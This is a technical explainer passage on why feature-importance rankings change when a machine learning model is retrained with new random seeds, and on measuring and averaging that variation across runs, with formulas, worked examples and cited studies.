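# Averaging explanations or model parameters over repeated training runs to stabilise feature rankings

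## Why retraining changes which features look important

A feature ranking lists the inputs of a machine learning model in order of how much each contributes to the model's output. Lenders use such rankings to justify credit decisions, and biomedical researchers use them to look for markers of disease. The order depends partly on chance, because training a model involves random choices. Retraining on the same data with new random choices can produce a model that predicts about as well but gives a different feature ranking. One response is to train the model many times and average the results. This is meant to produce a stable ranking, one that changes little when someone repeats the whole procedure, though a stable ranking can still be wrong.

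In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) trained 500 neural networks on German Credit, a standard benchmark of about a thousand loan applicants. The networks had the same architecture and training data and similar accuracy, and differed only in their random starting point. The researchers then compared the five features that mattered most to each prediction, using 24 of the networks and the same test applicants. On average, two networks shared little more than one feature out of five. Two different applicants under the same network shared one out of five, so replacing the network changed the list almost as much as replacing the applicant. German Credit is an extreme case, and on Adult, a larger dataset about income, the networks shared about four of the five.

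### What a seed controls

A neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice of function replaces negative values with zero, and then a whole layer computes

$$h = \max(0,\; Wx + b),$$

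where $x$ is the layer's input, $W$ the table of its weights and $b$ the list of its biases. The output $h$ is the input to the next layer, and the last layer gives the prediction. The weights and biases together are the network's parameters.

Neural networks usually have many parameters. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise spoken letters from 617 acoustic measurements. Each network had two hidden layers of 256 units and 26 outputs, which makes 230,682 parameters in all, and only about 5,600 recordings to train on.

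Training starts from random parameters, because two units in a layer that began with identical weights would receive identical corrections and stay identical. The algorithm takes a small batch of cases, measures the prediction error with a loss function, calculates how the loss would change with each parameter, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this thousands of times. The order of the batches is also random, and training often uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each step. A number called the seed fixes all these random choices. One complete training is a run, and a new seed gives a new run.

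Apicella and colleagues varied the starting weights, the batch order and the dropout pattern one at a time, training 100 networks for each. With the smallest batches, mean accuracy on a spoken-letter dataset stayed between 86.2% and 86.4% regardless of which one they varied. Their choice had more effect on how much the networks agreed about which features were important. On tabular data, varying the starting weights generally lowered agreement the most, while on images the three had more similar effects.

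The seed controls different things in other kinds of model. Gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, have no starting weights, so their seed typically picks the random subset of rows or columns used to train each tree. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) turned off this subsampling in the XGBoost library and got the same ranking from all 50 seeds.

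### How features get their scores

A feature attribution is a score for how much an input feature contributes to a model's output, either for one case (local) or over a dataset (global). Here, $f(x)$ is the model's output on case $x$, $x_j$ is the value of feature $j$, and $R(f)$ is the model's average loss on test data. Five families of attribution are common in work on retraining.

Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes as the feature changes:

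$$\phi_j(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j}.$$

Black and colleagues used this score. It can be close to zero for a feature that matters, if the output happens to be flat around $x$. Integrated Gradients addresses this by adding up gradients along a straight path from a reference input $x'$, such as all zeros:

$$\phi_j(x) = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x-x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\, d\alpha .$$

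Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it. For a model with $d$ features, the value of feature $j$ is the change in output from adding $j$ to a set $S$ of other features, averaged over all such sets:

$$\phi_j(x) = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v_x(S\cup\{j\}) - v_x(S)\big].$$

Here $v_x(S)$ is the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep their values from $x$ and the other features take theirs from rows of a background dataset. With 20 features, the sum has 524,288 terms. SHAP, the most widely used family of Shapley methods, therefore often estimates the sum by sampling, although faster exact methods exist for tree-based models.

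Permutation importance shuffles one column of the test data, which breaks its link with the outcome, and records how much the loss rises:

$$I_j = R(f \text{ with column } j \text{ shuffled}) - R(f).$$

LOCO, short for leave one covariate out, refits the model without the feature. In the notation of Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, with $f^{-j}$ for the refitted model, the score is

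$$\psi_j = R(f^{-j}) - R(f).$$

Shuffling a feature and refitting the model without it can give very different estimates of the feature's importance when the data contains a near-copy of it. Shuffling may reduce the performance of a model that happens to use the feature, whereas a refitted model can use the copy instead and perform almost as well.

Learned masks build the attribution into the training. Uçar and Hajiramezanali (2022), in *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking*, train a small network $M$ that outputs one number per feature, and multiply the input by the squares of those numbers before the predictor sees it:

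$$m = M(x), \qquad x_{\text{masked}} = m^2 \odot x ,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. A penalty in the loss pushes mask entries towards zero, so a feature keeps a high value only if it earns its place in the prediction.

Permutation importance and LOCO are global from the start, since $R$ already averages over cases. Gradients and Shapley values are local, and the usual way to a global score is the mean of their absolute values over $N$ cases:

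$$\Phi_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\phi_j(x_i)| .$$

Without the absolute value, a feature that raises the output for half the cases and lowers it equally for the other half would score zero. Uçar and Hajiramezanali average the mask entries directly. Sorting the features by global score gives the ranking. The ranking keeps only the order of the scores, so two features with nearly equal scores can swap positions after a very small change in the model.

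### Four sources of change

Feature rankings differ between repeated runs because of the random seed, the data sample, the hyperparameters, or noise in the attribution method. Experiments often combine these sources of variation, and the combination affects what averaging can remove.

Changing only the random seed can change a feature ranking. Uçar and Hajiramezanali trained their masks ten times on synthetic data this way and got slightly different rankings. *Ensembling improves stability and power of feature selection for deep learning models* (Gyawali, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger effect, with little correlation between the importance scores from five random starts on two image datasets. Scores varied most for pixels with weak signals and those most correlated with other pixels. Some rankings barely change, however. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance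 Analysis* (2026) reports a mean rank correlation between seeds of 0.909 for a neural network and 0.990 for a random forest on elite football data, where 1 means the same order.

A different sample of data also changes the ranking. Researchers imitate this by drawing new splits into training and test sets, or by drawing bootstrap samples, datasets of the original size drawn from the original with replacement. Even a tiny change can show. When Black and colleagues held the seed fixed and left a single applicant out of the German Credit training data, pairs of networks shared only about two and a half of their top five features. Paillard and colleagues place the two sources in a standard decomposition of a model's excess error, the part that a perfect predictor would avoid:

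$$\mathcal{E} = \mathcal{E}_{\text{app}} + \mathcal{E}_{\text{est}} + \mathcal{E}_{\text{opt}} .$$

The approximation error $\mathcal{E}_{\text{app}}$ comes from the limits of the chosen model type, the estimation error $\mathcal{E}_{\text{est}}$ from finite training data, and the optimisation error $\mathcal{E}_{\text{opt}}$ from the randomness of training. Retraining on the same data with new seeds reveals only the optimisation error.

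Hyperparameters are settings that a person chooses, such as the number of layers or the strength of a penalty on large weights. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, count the seed among them, but it should be kept separate because nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another. Widening a layer changes the model's design, and an average over designs measures something different from an average over repeated runs of one design. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025), which covers combined biological measurements, treats layer size separately from random variation. Its dataset was small enough for every training step to use all of it, so batch order added no randomness.

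The last source of variation does not require retraining. Sampling-based SHAP gives a different answer each time it draws new background rows. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran it twice on a fixed credit model for the same applicant, whom the model confidently rejected, and the two top-three lists shared no features.

How much this noise matters compared with retraining depends on the data. When Caraker and colleagues explained a single network 20 times on a breast cancer dataset, using 50 background rows each time, 11% of feature pairs changed order in more than a tenth of comparisons. Across 20 retrained networks, the figure was 87%. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) also found far more variation between model seeds than between explainer seeds. But Hwang and colleagues found that the explainer contributed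 more variation than retraining on their two larger datasets, of about 45,000 rows each, while retraining generally contributed more on their two small ones. Researchers studying retraining therefore have to fix the background rows or use enough of them.

### Why many models fit equally well

An example with two identical features shows most of the reason retraining changes feature rankings. Suppose that $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, that the outcome is $y = 2x_1$, and that the model is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Every pair of weights with $w_1 + w_2 = 2$ predicts perfectly, so the feature ranking depends on the starting weights rather than on the data. Because the features are identical, each training step adds the same amount to both weights, and the difference between them never changes. A run that starts at $(0.3, 0.1)$ ends at $(1.1, 0.9)$ and ranks $x_1$ first, while a run that starts at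 $(0.1, 0.3)$ ends at $(0.9, 1.1)$ and ranks $x_2$ first, even though both models make the same predictions whenever $x_2 = x_1$.

Many features in real data are near-copies of each other. In the breast cancer data, a tumour's "worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98, and Caraker and colleagues found that two runs of a boosted-tree model ranked them in opposite orders 48% of the time. Each run also used its own split of the data, so the random seed does not account for all of these reversals.

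Large networks can also vary between training runs because their loss is not convex, so training can settle in many different minima depending on where it starts. Watson and colleagues trained convolutional networks on images of handwritten digits, and accuracy across seeds stayed within a few hundredths of a percentage point of 99.2%. Yet a simple classifier given only the SHAP values could identify which of two networks they came from about 97% of the time. Support vector machines, whose training problem is convex, gave nearly indistinguishable explanations from one seed to the next.

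The name for this situation is the Rashomon effect: many models predict about equally well but rely on different features. The statistician Leo Breiman brought the term into machine learning in 2001, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one incident. Its formal counterpart is the Rashomon set, which contains every model $f$ of a given type $\mathcal{F}$ whose loss $L(f)$ is within a small tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best:

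$$\mathcal{R}_\epsilon = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L^* + \epsilon \},$$

where $L^*$ is the lowest loss that any model of the type achieves. Nobody can list this set for a neural network, so Apicella and colleagues approximated it with the runs they had trained. A larger set did not reliably mean more disagreement about features. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes the same freedom as underspecification: choices as arbitrary as the seed leave ordinary test performance intact and still change how a model behaves in use.

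Black and colleagues proved that even if two models agree on every prediction, their gradient attributions can differ. Their construction starts with a two-label classifier and any bounded, continuous, piecewise smooth function $g$ unrelated to the task. In each region where the classifier gives one label, a constant is added to $g$ so that its sign matches that label. The new model assigns the same labels as the old one, but its gradients are those of $g$ everywhere except in thin strips along the boundaries, because adding a constant leaves slopes unchanged. Training is unlikely to produce such a contrived model, so the theorem shows that matching predictions don't guarantee matching gradients, but it is weak evidence about typical networks. For more typical models, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, compared many methods on tabular datasets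 under repeated random splits. They found no association between the accuracy of the predictions and the stability of the interpretations, so picking the most accurate run does not solve the problem.

The remaining option is to use many runs, and there are three ways to average over $M$ of them. Explanation averaging computes attributions for each run and then averages them. Prediction averaging combines the runs' outputs into one ensemble predictor and explains the ensemble. Parameter averaging takes the mean of the runs' weights and biases, position by position, and explains the single new network that results.

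## Measuring how much a ranking changes between runs

Averaging requires extra training runs and is unnecessary when the ranking barely changes between runs. So the first step is to measure the variation by training the model several times, computing a global ranking from each run, and comparing every pair of rankings. With $M$ runs there are $M(M-1)/2$ pairs, so 20 runs give 190 comparisons.

Feature rankings should be computed on the same cases in every run. If each run uses its own test set, two rankings can differ because the cases differ, even if the models are the same. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) describes a check for experiments whose runs have different but overlapping test sets. The check measures how well the top features agree when one model is explained on two separate groups of cases, when two models are explained on the same group, and when two models are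 explained on separate groups. All groups have the same size, because attributions from fewer cases are noisier. Poor agreement in the single-model comparison means the groups are too small to reveal much about retraining.

### Three measures of agreement

Spearman's rank correlation compares two whole rankings. It is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two lists of ranks, and tied features get the average of the ranks they occupy, as *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) specifies. For $d$ features without ties it simplifies to

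$$\rho_S = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{j}(a_j-b_j)^2}{d(d^2-1)},$$

where $a_j$ and $b_j$ are the ranks of feature $j$ in the two runs. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated rankings score about 0.

Top-$k$ overlap ignores everything below a chosen cutoff. If $A_k$ and $B_k$ are the sets of the $k$ highest-ranked features in the two runs, their Jaccard similarity is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

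$$J_k = \frac{|A_k\cap B_k|}{|A_k\cup B_k|}.$$

Two top-five lists that share four features score 4/6, or 0.67, and lists that share three score 3/7, or 0.43. The order within the top $k$ does not affect the score.

The flip rate of a pair of features is the share of run pairs that rank the two features in opposite orders. If a run places feature $i$ above feature $j$ with probability $p$, two independent runs order them differently with probability $2p(1-p)$, which reaches its maximum of one half when $p = 1/2$. Caraker and colleagues derive this maximum rate for two interchangeable features in a boosted-tree model. Averaging over all pairs of features gives a flip rate for the whole ranking. Kendall's tau, another common measure, is one minus twice this average when there are no ties.

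Suppose one run ranks five features A, B, C, D, E and a second run ranks them A, C, B, D, E. Only B and C move, by one place each, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the Spearman correlation is $1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. One of the ten feature pairs changes order, so the flip rate is 10%. But the top two features are A and B in the first run and A and C in the second. These sets share one feature out of the three they contain between them, so the top-2 Jaccard similarity is 0.33.

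Other rankings give different combinations of scores when compared with the first run:

| Ranking compared with A, B, C, D, E | Spearman | Top-2 Jaccard | Feature pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B, D, E | 0.9 | 0.33 | 10% |
| B, A, C, E, D | 0.8 | 1 | 20% |
| C, B, A, E, D | 0.5 | 0.33 | 40% |
| B, C, D, E, A | 0 | 0.33 | 40% |

The ranking in the first row is closer to the original than the second row's by Spearman correlation and flip rate, but further away by top-2 overlap. The last two rows have the same flip rate, but their correlations differ because Spearman's formula squares the distance each feature moves, and in the last row A falls from first place to last.

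The choice of measure can also change which model looks most stable. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained six models to predict from 47 features whether medical supplies would travel by air or by land and sea. They trained each model 100 times, with a new split of the data each time, and computed SHAP rankings for the first 20 runs. Logistic regression was the most stable by Spearman correlation over all 47 features, at 0.917, while two tree ensembles averaged 0.76 to 0.79. But the tree ensembles were the most stable by Jaccard similarity of the top five features, at 0.80 and 0.76, and one of the neural networks scored 0.38.

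### Reshuffling among irrelevant features

The tree ensembles had low Spearman correlations because many of the 47 features had almost no influence on their predictions. Such features have attributions near zero in every run, so their order is mostly random. Whether one of them ranks 38th or 45th makes no practical difference, but measures over the whole list count a swap at the bottom as much as one at the top.

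The effect can be large. Suppose that a model has $d$ features, that the most important ones keep their places in every run, and that the other $m$ come in random order. The expected Spearman correlation between two runs is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\rho_S] = 1 - \frac{m(m^2-1)}{d(d^2-1)}.$$

With 50 features, 40 of them irrelevant, this is 0.49 and the average flip rate is 32%. Both figures make the ranking look unstable, although the ten relevant features keep the same ranks in every run.

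When a list is long, the correlation can also stay high even though the top features change. If the top five of 50 features trade places with the next five and the other 40 stay where they are, the Spearman correlation is 0.99 and the top-5 Jaccard similarity is zero. Balfaqih and Arief found a milder case when they averaged each model's attributions over its runs and compared different types of model. The correlations over all features were between 0.83 and 0.98, because most features barely mattered in any of the models, but the top-5 similarity averaged only 0.44.

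Correlations from lists of different lengths are hard to compare for a similar reason. Swapping two neighbours lowers the Spearman correlation by 0.1 in a list of five and by about 0.0001 in a list of 50. In *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), rankings of all features from different training sets had correlations of 0.84 to 0.94. Rankings within a subset of 7 to 12 similar features had correlations of 0.57 to 0.66, although the subset as a whole kept its position in the full ranking.

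Top-$k$ overlap avoids the noise at the bottom of the ranking but depends on the cutoff. If two nearly equal features on either side of the cutoff swap places, the top-5 score can fall from 1 to 0.67, so several values of $k$ are worth trying. Plotting each feature's ranks over all the runs also helps. For example, *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) reports that one variable came first in 96 of 100 models of credit card default, while variables in the middle of the list moved more.

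### Separating the seed from the data

When both the seed and the data change between runs, these measures can't show whether the seed or the data caused the disagreement. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) compared models within an ensemble trained on resampled Framingham heart data. One model ranked diastolic and systolic blood pressure as the two most important predictors, while some others ranked them at the bottom. The comparison doesn't show how much the ranking would have changed with a new seed alone.

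A crossed design answers the question. The researcher draws several bootstrap samples and trains on each of them with the same set of seeds. Five samples and five seeds give 25 runs and 300 pairs of runs:

- In 50 pairs, the runs share a sample and have different seeds, so any disagreement comes from the seed.
- In 50 pairs, the runs share a seed and have different samples.
- In 200 pairs, both differ, as they would if another team collected new data and trained its own model.

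The same runs can split the variance of each feature's attribution. For seed $s$ and bootstrap sample $b$,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\phi_j) = \mathbb{E}_b\big[\operatorname{Var}_s(\phi_j \mid b)\big] + \operatorname{Var}_b\big(\mathbb{E}_s[\phi_j \mid b]\big).$$

The first term is the variance between seeds within one sample, averaged over the samples. The second is the variance between the samples' mean attributions. With only a few seeds per sample, those means still contain some seed noise, which makes the second term look larger than it is. Averaging over seeds can remove most of the variation if the first term dominates, but not if the second does, however many seeds the researcher uses.

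Victor (2026), in *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?*, studied 13 coral samples, each with 90,579 molecular measurements. The experiment combined all 20 random seeds with all 13 training sets, each of which left out a different sample. In each run, Victor ranked the measurements by their gradients in a neural network and kept the top ones of each type, such as genes or proteins. Victor then compared the selections with an index that is 0 for random choices and 1 for identical ones. Runs with the same training set and different seeds scored between 0.00 and 0.06, no better than chance. Runs with the same seed and different training sets scored between 0.13 and 0.30, so the selection depended more on the network's starting weights than on which sample was left out. As a control, Victor selected measurements with a t-test, which uses no random numbers and so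 chose the same ones for every seed. Its selections scored between 0.52 and 0.73 across training sets.

This is an extreme case, and the seed's share of the variation is probably smaller in a fully trained model with more data. The network took only 20 small training steps before scoring the measurements, so its weights were still close to their initial values. Any two training sets also shared 11 of their 12 samples, whereas bootstrap samples would have differed much more.

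### How stable rankings are in practice

Gan and colleagues measured stability on a much larger scale, with 13 classification datasets and 13 regression datasets. They trained each model on 100 random selections of 70% of the data. The models included linear models, decision trees, random forests, boosted trees and a neural network with two hidden layers. The rankings came from the models' own coefficients or splits, from permutation importance, from Shapley values, and from several methods for neural networks such as Integrated Gradients. Their main measure was the average overlap of the top ten features:

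$$AO_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{h=1}^{k}\frac{|A_h\cap B_h|}{h}.$$

Average overlap is the mean of the overlaps for the top one, the top two, and so on up to the top $k$, so the highest places count most. In the five-feature example, the top-2 average overlap with the original ranking is 0.75 for A, C, B, D, E and 0.5 for B, A, C, E, D. Jaccard similarity gave the second ranking the higher score.

Stability varied widely between methods and datasets. On a DNA sequencing dataset, permutation importance with a random forest scored above 0.9, and every other method scored below 0.3. Logistic regression with a ridge penalty scored 0.806 on a tumour dataset and 0.224 on the DNA data, although both datasets have more features than cases. Random forests were the most stable on average, whether the ranking came from their splits or from permutation. Shapley values and the neural network methods were the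 least stable. The network may have done poorly partly because it was trained for only two passes through the data for classification and ten for regression.

The finding that accuracy does not predict stability comes from plotting one against the other for each dataset, with one point per method and a fitted line. The slope was statistically significant for only two classification datasets and two regression datasets. One of these four was a genomics dataset on which the neural network methods scored almost zero for both accuracy and stability, which was enough to create the slope. No slope was significant when each method was plotted separately across datasets. The plots had so few points and so much scatter that a moderate relationship could have gone unnoticed. However, on a wine-quality dataset, most methods had a stability of around 0.9 even though accuracy was only about 0.5 on the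 study's scale. Rankings could also be unstable when predictions were stable.

These results cannot isolate the effect of a new seed, because every repetition used different data. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* examines that effect directly. The researchers trained networks on measurements from 60 samples of human lung cells, half of them infected with influenza, and ranked 351 features by SHAP. The randomness came from the starting weights and dropout. Even the eight features with the best average ranks moved between the top 1% and the middle of the list. Some features that usually ranked very low occasionally ranked near the top, so a researcher with only one run could have mistaken one of them for a marker of infection. A single summary number can miss such jumps, and agreement between runs was generally high here by a version of Kendall's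 tau that gives extra weight to the top ranks.

The runs also tended to disagree about which biological functions mattered. When the researchers matched the features to known functions, the ten functions most common among the important features tended to differ between runs, so the networks were not just swapping molecules that carry the same biological information. In a separate experiment that also varied the layer sizes, a random forest given only the top 10% of features from each network still separated infected from uninfected samples almost perfectly. Testing whether the selected features predict well therefore does not show which run's list to trust. The researchers advise training several times and inspecting how much each feature's rank varies.

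### Why explanation-quality scores miss the problem

Watson and colleagues had drawn attention to this kind of inconsistency in 2021, by comparing networks with identical architectures. They changed only the seed, the order of the training data or the dropout rate. Their measure of consistency uses the classifier that told networks apart by their SHAP values. If its accuracy is $q$, the consistency of a pair of models is

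$$C = 1 - 2\,|q - 0.5| ,$$

and the score for an architecture is the average over pairs. A classifier that can only guess gives 1, and one that is always right gives 0. On handwritten digits, support vector machines scored 0.94 and single neural networks scored between 0 and 0.07 with SHAP. A larger network for chest X-rays scored 0.33.

This test is demanding because the classifier can distinguish two networks by a small but regular difference in a few pixels, even if both rank the important pixels in the same order. A score near zero therefore means that the explanations differ systematically, though the difference may be small.

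Watson and colleagues also examined whether standard scores for explanation quality would reveal the inconsistency. Infidelity measures how badly an explanation predicts the change in a model's output when its input changes. Sensitivity measures how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Across the models, the correlation with consistency was only 0.4 for infidelity and −0.3 for sensitivity. Both scores are calculated for one model at a time, and an explanation can describe its own model accurately even if a retrained model would rely on other features.

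Balfaqih and Arief's freight models are a more recent example. Replacing the five features with the highest SHAP scores by their average values changed the predicted probabilities by 18.3 percentage points, compared with 4.7 points for five random features. In a variant that replaced features with randomly drawn values, the SHAP ranking beat all 20 random orderings in each of the 20 explained runs of every model. The explanations therefore identified features that each model used, even for the neural network that kept, on average, fewer than three of its top five features from one run to the next.

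## Choosing what to average: explanations, predictions or parameters

Whether and how to average over runs depends on what the ranking is for. People use rankings to explain a deployed model, to learn what a training procedure tends to produce, or to find out which features carry information about the outcome.

### What the ranking should describe

Suppose a lender trains ten credit models, nine of which rely mainly on income and one on savings. If the lender deploys the model that relies on savings, an average over all ten will still rank income first. A rejected applicant who earns more because of that ranking may well be rejected again. The lender should explain the deployed model alone, even if a new seed would have changed the explanation. Averaging gives the right explanation only if the lender also uses the ensemble or the parameter-averaged network to make its decisions.

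Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, tested what kind of explanation helps in this situation. They trained a logistic regression on loans from the LendingClub platform, ranked each applicant's features by two versions of the Shapley value, and set the top features to their average values one at a time. The interventional version is the one defined earlier. The observational version fills in missing features with values plausible given the known ones, so it can credit a feature that the model ignores but that is correlated with one it uses. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking.

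A researcher may instead want to know what a training procedure tends to learn. The quantity of interest is then the expected attribution over repeated training, which explanation averaging estimates directly:

$$\mathbb{E}_f[\phi_j(f)] \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\phi_j(f_m),$$

where $f_m$ is the model from run $m$. Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, use this average for models refitted on different training data. If only the seed changes, the average describes what the procedure tends to learn from one particular dataset.

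The expected attribution can differ from a feature's true importance, and more runs do not reduce that difference. Golchian and Wright used boosted trees to predict the quality of red wine from its chemistry. They deleted 40% of the measurements at random, filled each gap with the feature's mean, and averaged the importance scores over 15 refits. The average greatly understated the importance of alcohol, the top feature in the complete data. Every refit used the same filled-in values, so averaging could not correct the error.

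In scientific work the question is usually about the data. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, define a feature's intrinsic importance as the predictive performance that the best possible predictor loses when the feature is unavailable. In terms of average loss, this is

$$\psi^*_j = R(f_*^{-j}) - R(f_*),$$

where $f_*$ is the best predictor that uses all the features and $f_*^{-j}$ the best one that does not use feature $j$. No trained model appears in this definition. LOCO estimates the same quantity by putting trained models in place of the best predictors.

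When the question is about the data, changing the model or the type of Shapley value may be more useful than averaging. Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then trained a Lasso model, a linear model whose penalty sets many weights to zero and tends to keep only a few genes from each correlated group. Observational Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional ones. Interventional values worked about as well when the Lasso was replaced with an elastic net, whose penalty spreads weight over correlated genes. The elastic net took seconds to fit, whereas one part of the observational calculation took six hours.

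### When explanation and prediction averaging agree

For many local attributions, averaging the explanations and explaining the average prediction give exactly the same scores. Write the ensemble's output as

$$\bar f(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f_m(x).$$

The two results are equal whenever the attribution is linear in the model's output, meaning that adding two models' outputs adds their attributions and rescaling a model's output rescales its attributions by the same factor.

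Gradients are linear because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. Integrated Gradients takes an integral of gradients and multiplies it by a constant that does not depend on the model, so it is linear too. As Paillard and colleagues write it out,

$$(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \bar f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_m\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha .$$

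For Shapley values, let $b_1,\dots,b_K$ be the background rows, and let $(x_S, b_{k,\bar S})$ be a case that takes the features in $S$ from $x$ and the others from row $b_k$. The value of a set of features under the ensemble is

$$v_x(S) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar f(x_S, b_{k,\bar S}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_m(x_S, b_{k,\bar S})\right],$$

which is the average of the values under the separate runs. The Shapley formula adds up differences between such values, with weights that depend only on the number of features. The ensemble's Shapley values are therefore the average of the runs' Shapley values. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) states the result formally for both SHAP and Integrated Gradients. It extends to weighted ensembles, as *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows for Shapley values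 and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) for path-based attributions.

The proof requires every run to use the same case, reference input and background rows. If each run draws its background from its own bootstrap sample, the terms in square brackets refer to different rows and the equality fails. More elaborate methods have further conditions. For example, in *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which follows a feature's effects through a causal graph, the equality holds only if all the models share the graph and the mechanisms connecting its features.

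The averaged explanations must also be for the same output. Classifiers trained with different seeds may predict different classes for the same applicant, and if each explanation is for its own model's prediction, the average mixes reasons for approval with reasons for rejection. Black and colleagues avoided this by computing every model's gradients for the class that most models predicted.

Parameter averaging does not satisfy such an identity in general. In a linear model, averaging the weights also averages the outputs, so all three methods give the same signed attributions. But a neural network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so a network with averaged weights can make different predictions from every individual run and from the ensemble.

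### Absolute values and probabilities

The equality doesn't hold for the usual global score, because that score takes absolute values. Many common tools compute it, according to *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2022). Suppose feature A has an attribution of +0.4 in one run and −0.2 in another, for the same case. The ensemble's attribution is 0.1, but the average of the two absolute values is 0.3. If feature B has an attribution of +0.2 in both runs, its score is 0.2 by either method. So B ranks above A if the researcher takes absolute values after averaging, but below A if the researcher takes them before.

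The score from prediction averaging cannot exceed the average of the runs' absolute scores, and the two are equal only if the runs agree on the sign in every case. The difference matters most for features with little real effect. Suppose a feature's local attribution is normally distributed across runs, with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The average absolute value is about $0.8s$ regardless of the number of runs, while the absolute value of the average over $M$ runs is typically about $0.8s/\sqrt{M}$, or $0.16s$ with 25 runs. Taking absolute values before averaging therefore makes a feature look important when the runs disagree about its sign.

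Averaging the absolute values of local scores can rank a feature highly even if its effect changes direction between runs. This is an error if the ranking should describe the data, but not if it should describe a typical run, because a feature that raises an applicant's score in half of the runs and lowers it in the other half still affects the decision in every run. A researcher who keeps the signed local scores can average them before or after taking absolute values without any more training. A large difference between the two results shows that the runs disagree about the direction of a feature's effect.

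The scale of the output also matters. A two-class classifier typically computes a logit, $z$, and converts it into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The equality holds within each scale, but averaging attributions of logits does not explain an ensemble that averages probabilities. For example, two runs with logits of 4 and 0 give probabilities of 0.98 and 0.50, which average 0.74, whereas the average logit of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88.

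The choice of scale can reverse a ranking, because the gradient of the probability equals the gradient of the logit multiplied by $p(1-p)$. This factor is 0.018 for the run with a logit of 4 and 0.25 for the run with a logit of 0, so the uncertain run has about 14 times as much weight:

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the logit, run with logit 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Gradient of the logit, run with logit 0 | 1 | 2 |
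| Average gradient of the logit | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Average gradient of the probability | 0.15 | 0.26 |

The top-ranked feature is A on the logit scale but B on the probability scale, so researchers should compute attributions on the same scale that the ensemble uses to average its outputs.

### Importance measured by loss

LOCO and permutation importance depend on the model's loss, which is not linear in its output. If two runs predict 1 and 3 and the true value is 2, each has a squared error of 1, but their average prediction has no error at all. In general, for a case with outcome $y$,

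$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(y-f_m)^2 = (y-\bar f)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(f_m-\bar f)^2 .$$

The last term measures how much the runs disagree. Let $D$ be its average over the test cases for the full models and $D^{-j}$ its average for the models refitted without feature $j$. Subtracting one version of the equation from the other gives the exact difference between the two methods for LOCO with squared error:

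$$\psi_j^{\text{expl}} - \psi_j^{\text{pred}} = D^{-j} - D .$$

Here $\psi_j^{\text{expl}}$ comes from explanation averaging and $\psi_j^{\text{pred}}$ from prediction averaging, which compares an ensemble of full models with an ensemble of models refitted without the feature. Suppose the full ensemble has a loss of 1.0 and its members have an average loss of 1.4. Without the feature, the ensemble loss is 1.3 and the average member loss is 1.6. Prediction averaging then gives the feature an importance of 0.3, and explanation averaging gives 0.2.

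Paillard and colleagues compared how well the two methods estimate intrinsic importance. Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, give an exact formula for the error under squared loss, leaving aside the noise from a finite test set:

$$\psi_j(f) - \psi_j^* = \lVert f^{-j}-f_*^{-j}\rVert^2 - \lVert f-f_*\rVert^2 ,$$

where the double bars denote the root mean square difference between two predictors over the population. Each squared distance is the excess error of one model, which Paillard and colleagues call its excess risk. They prove a similar result for other losses, with a term for the test noise:

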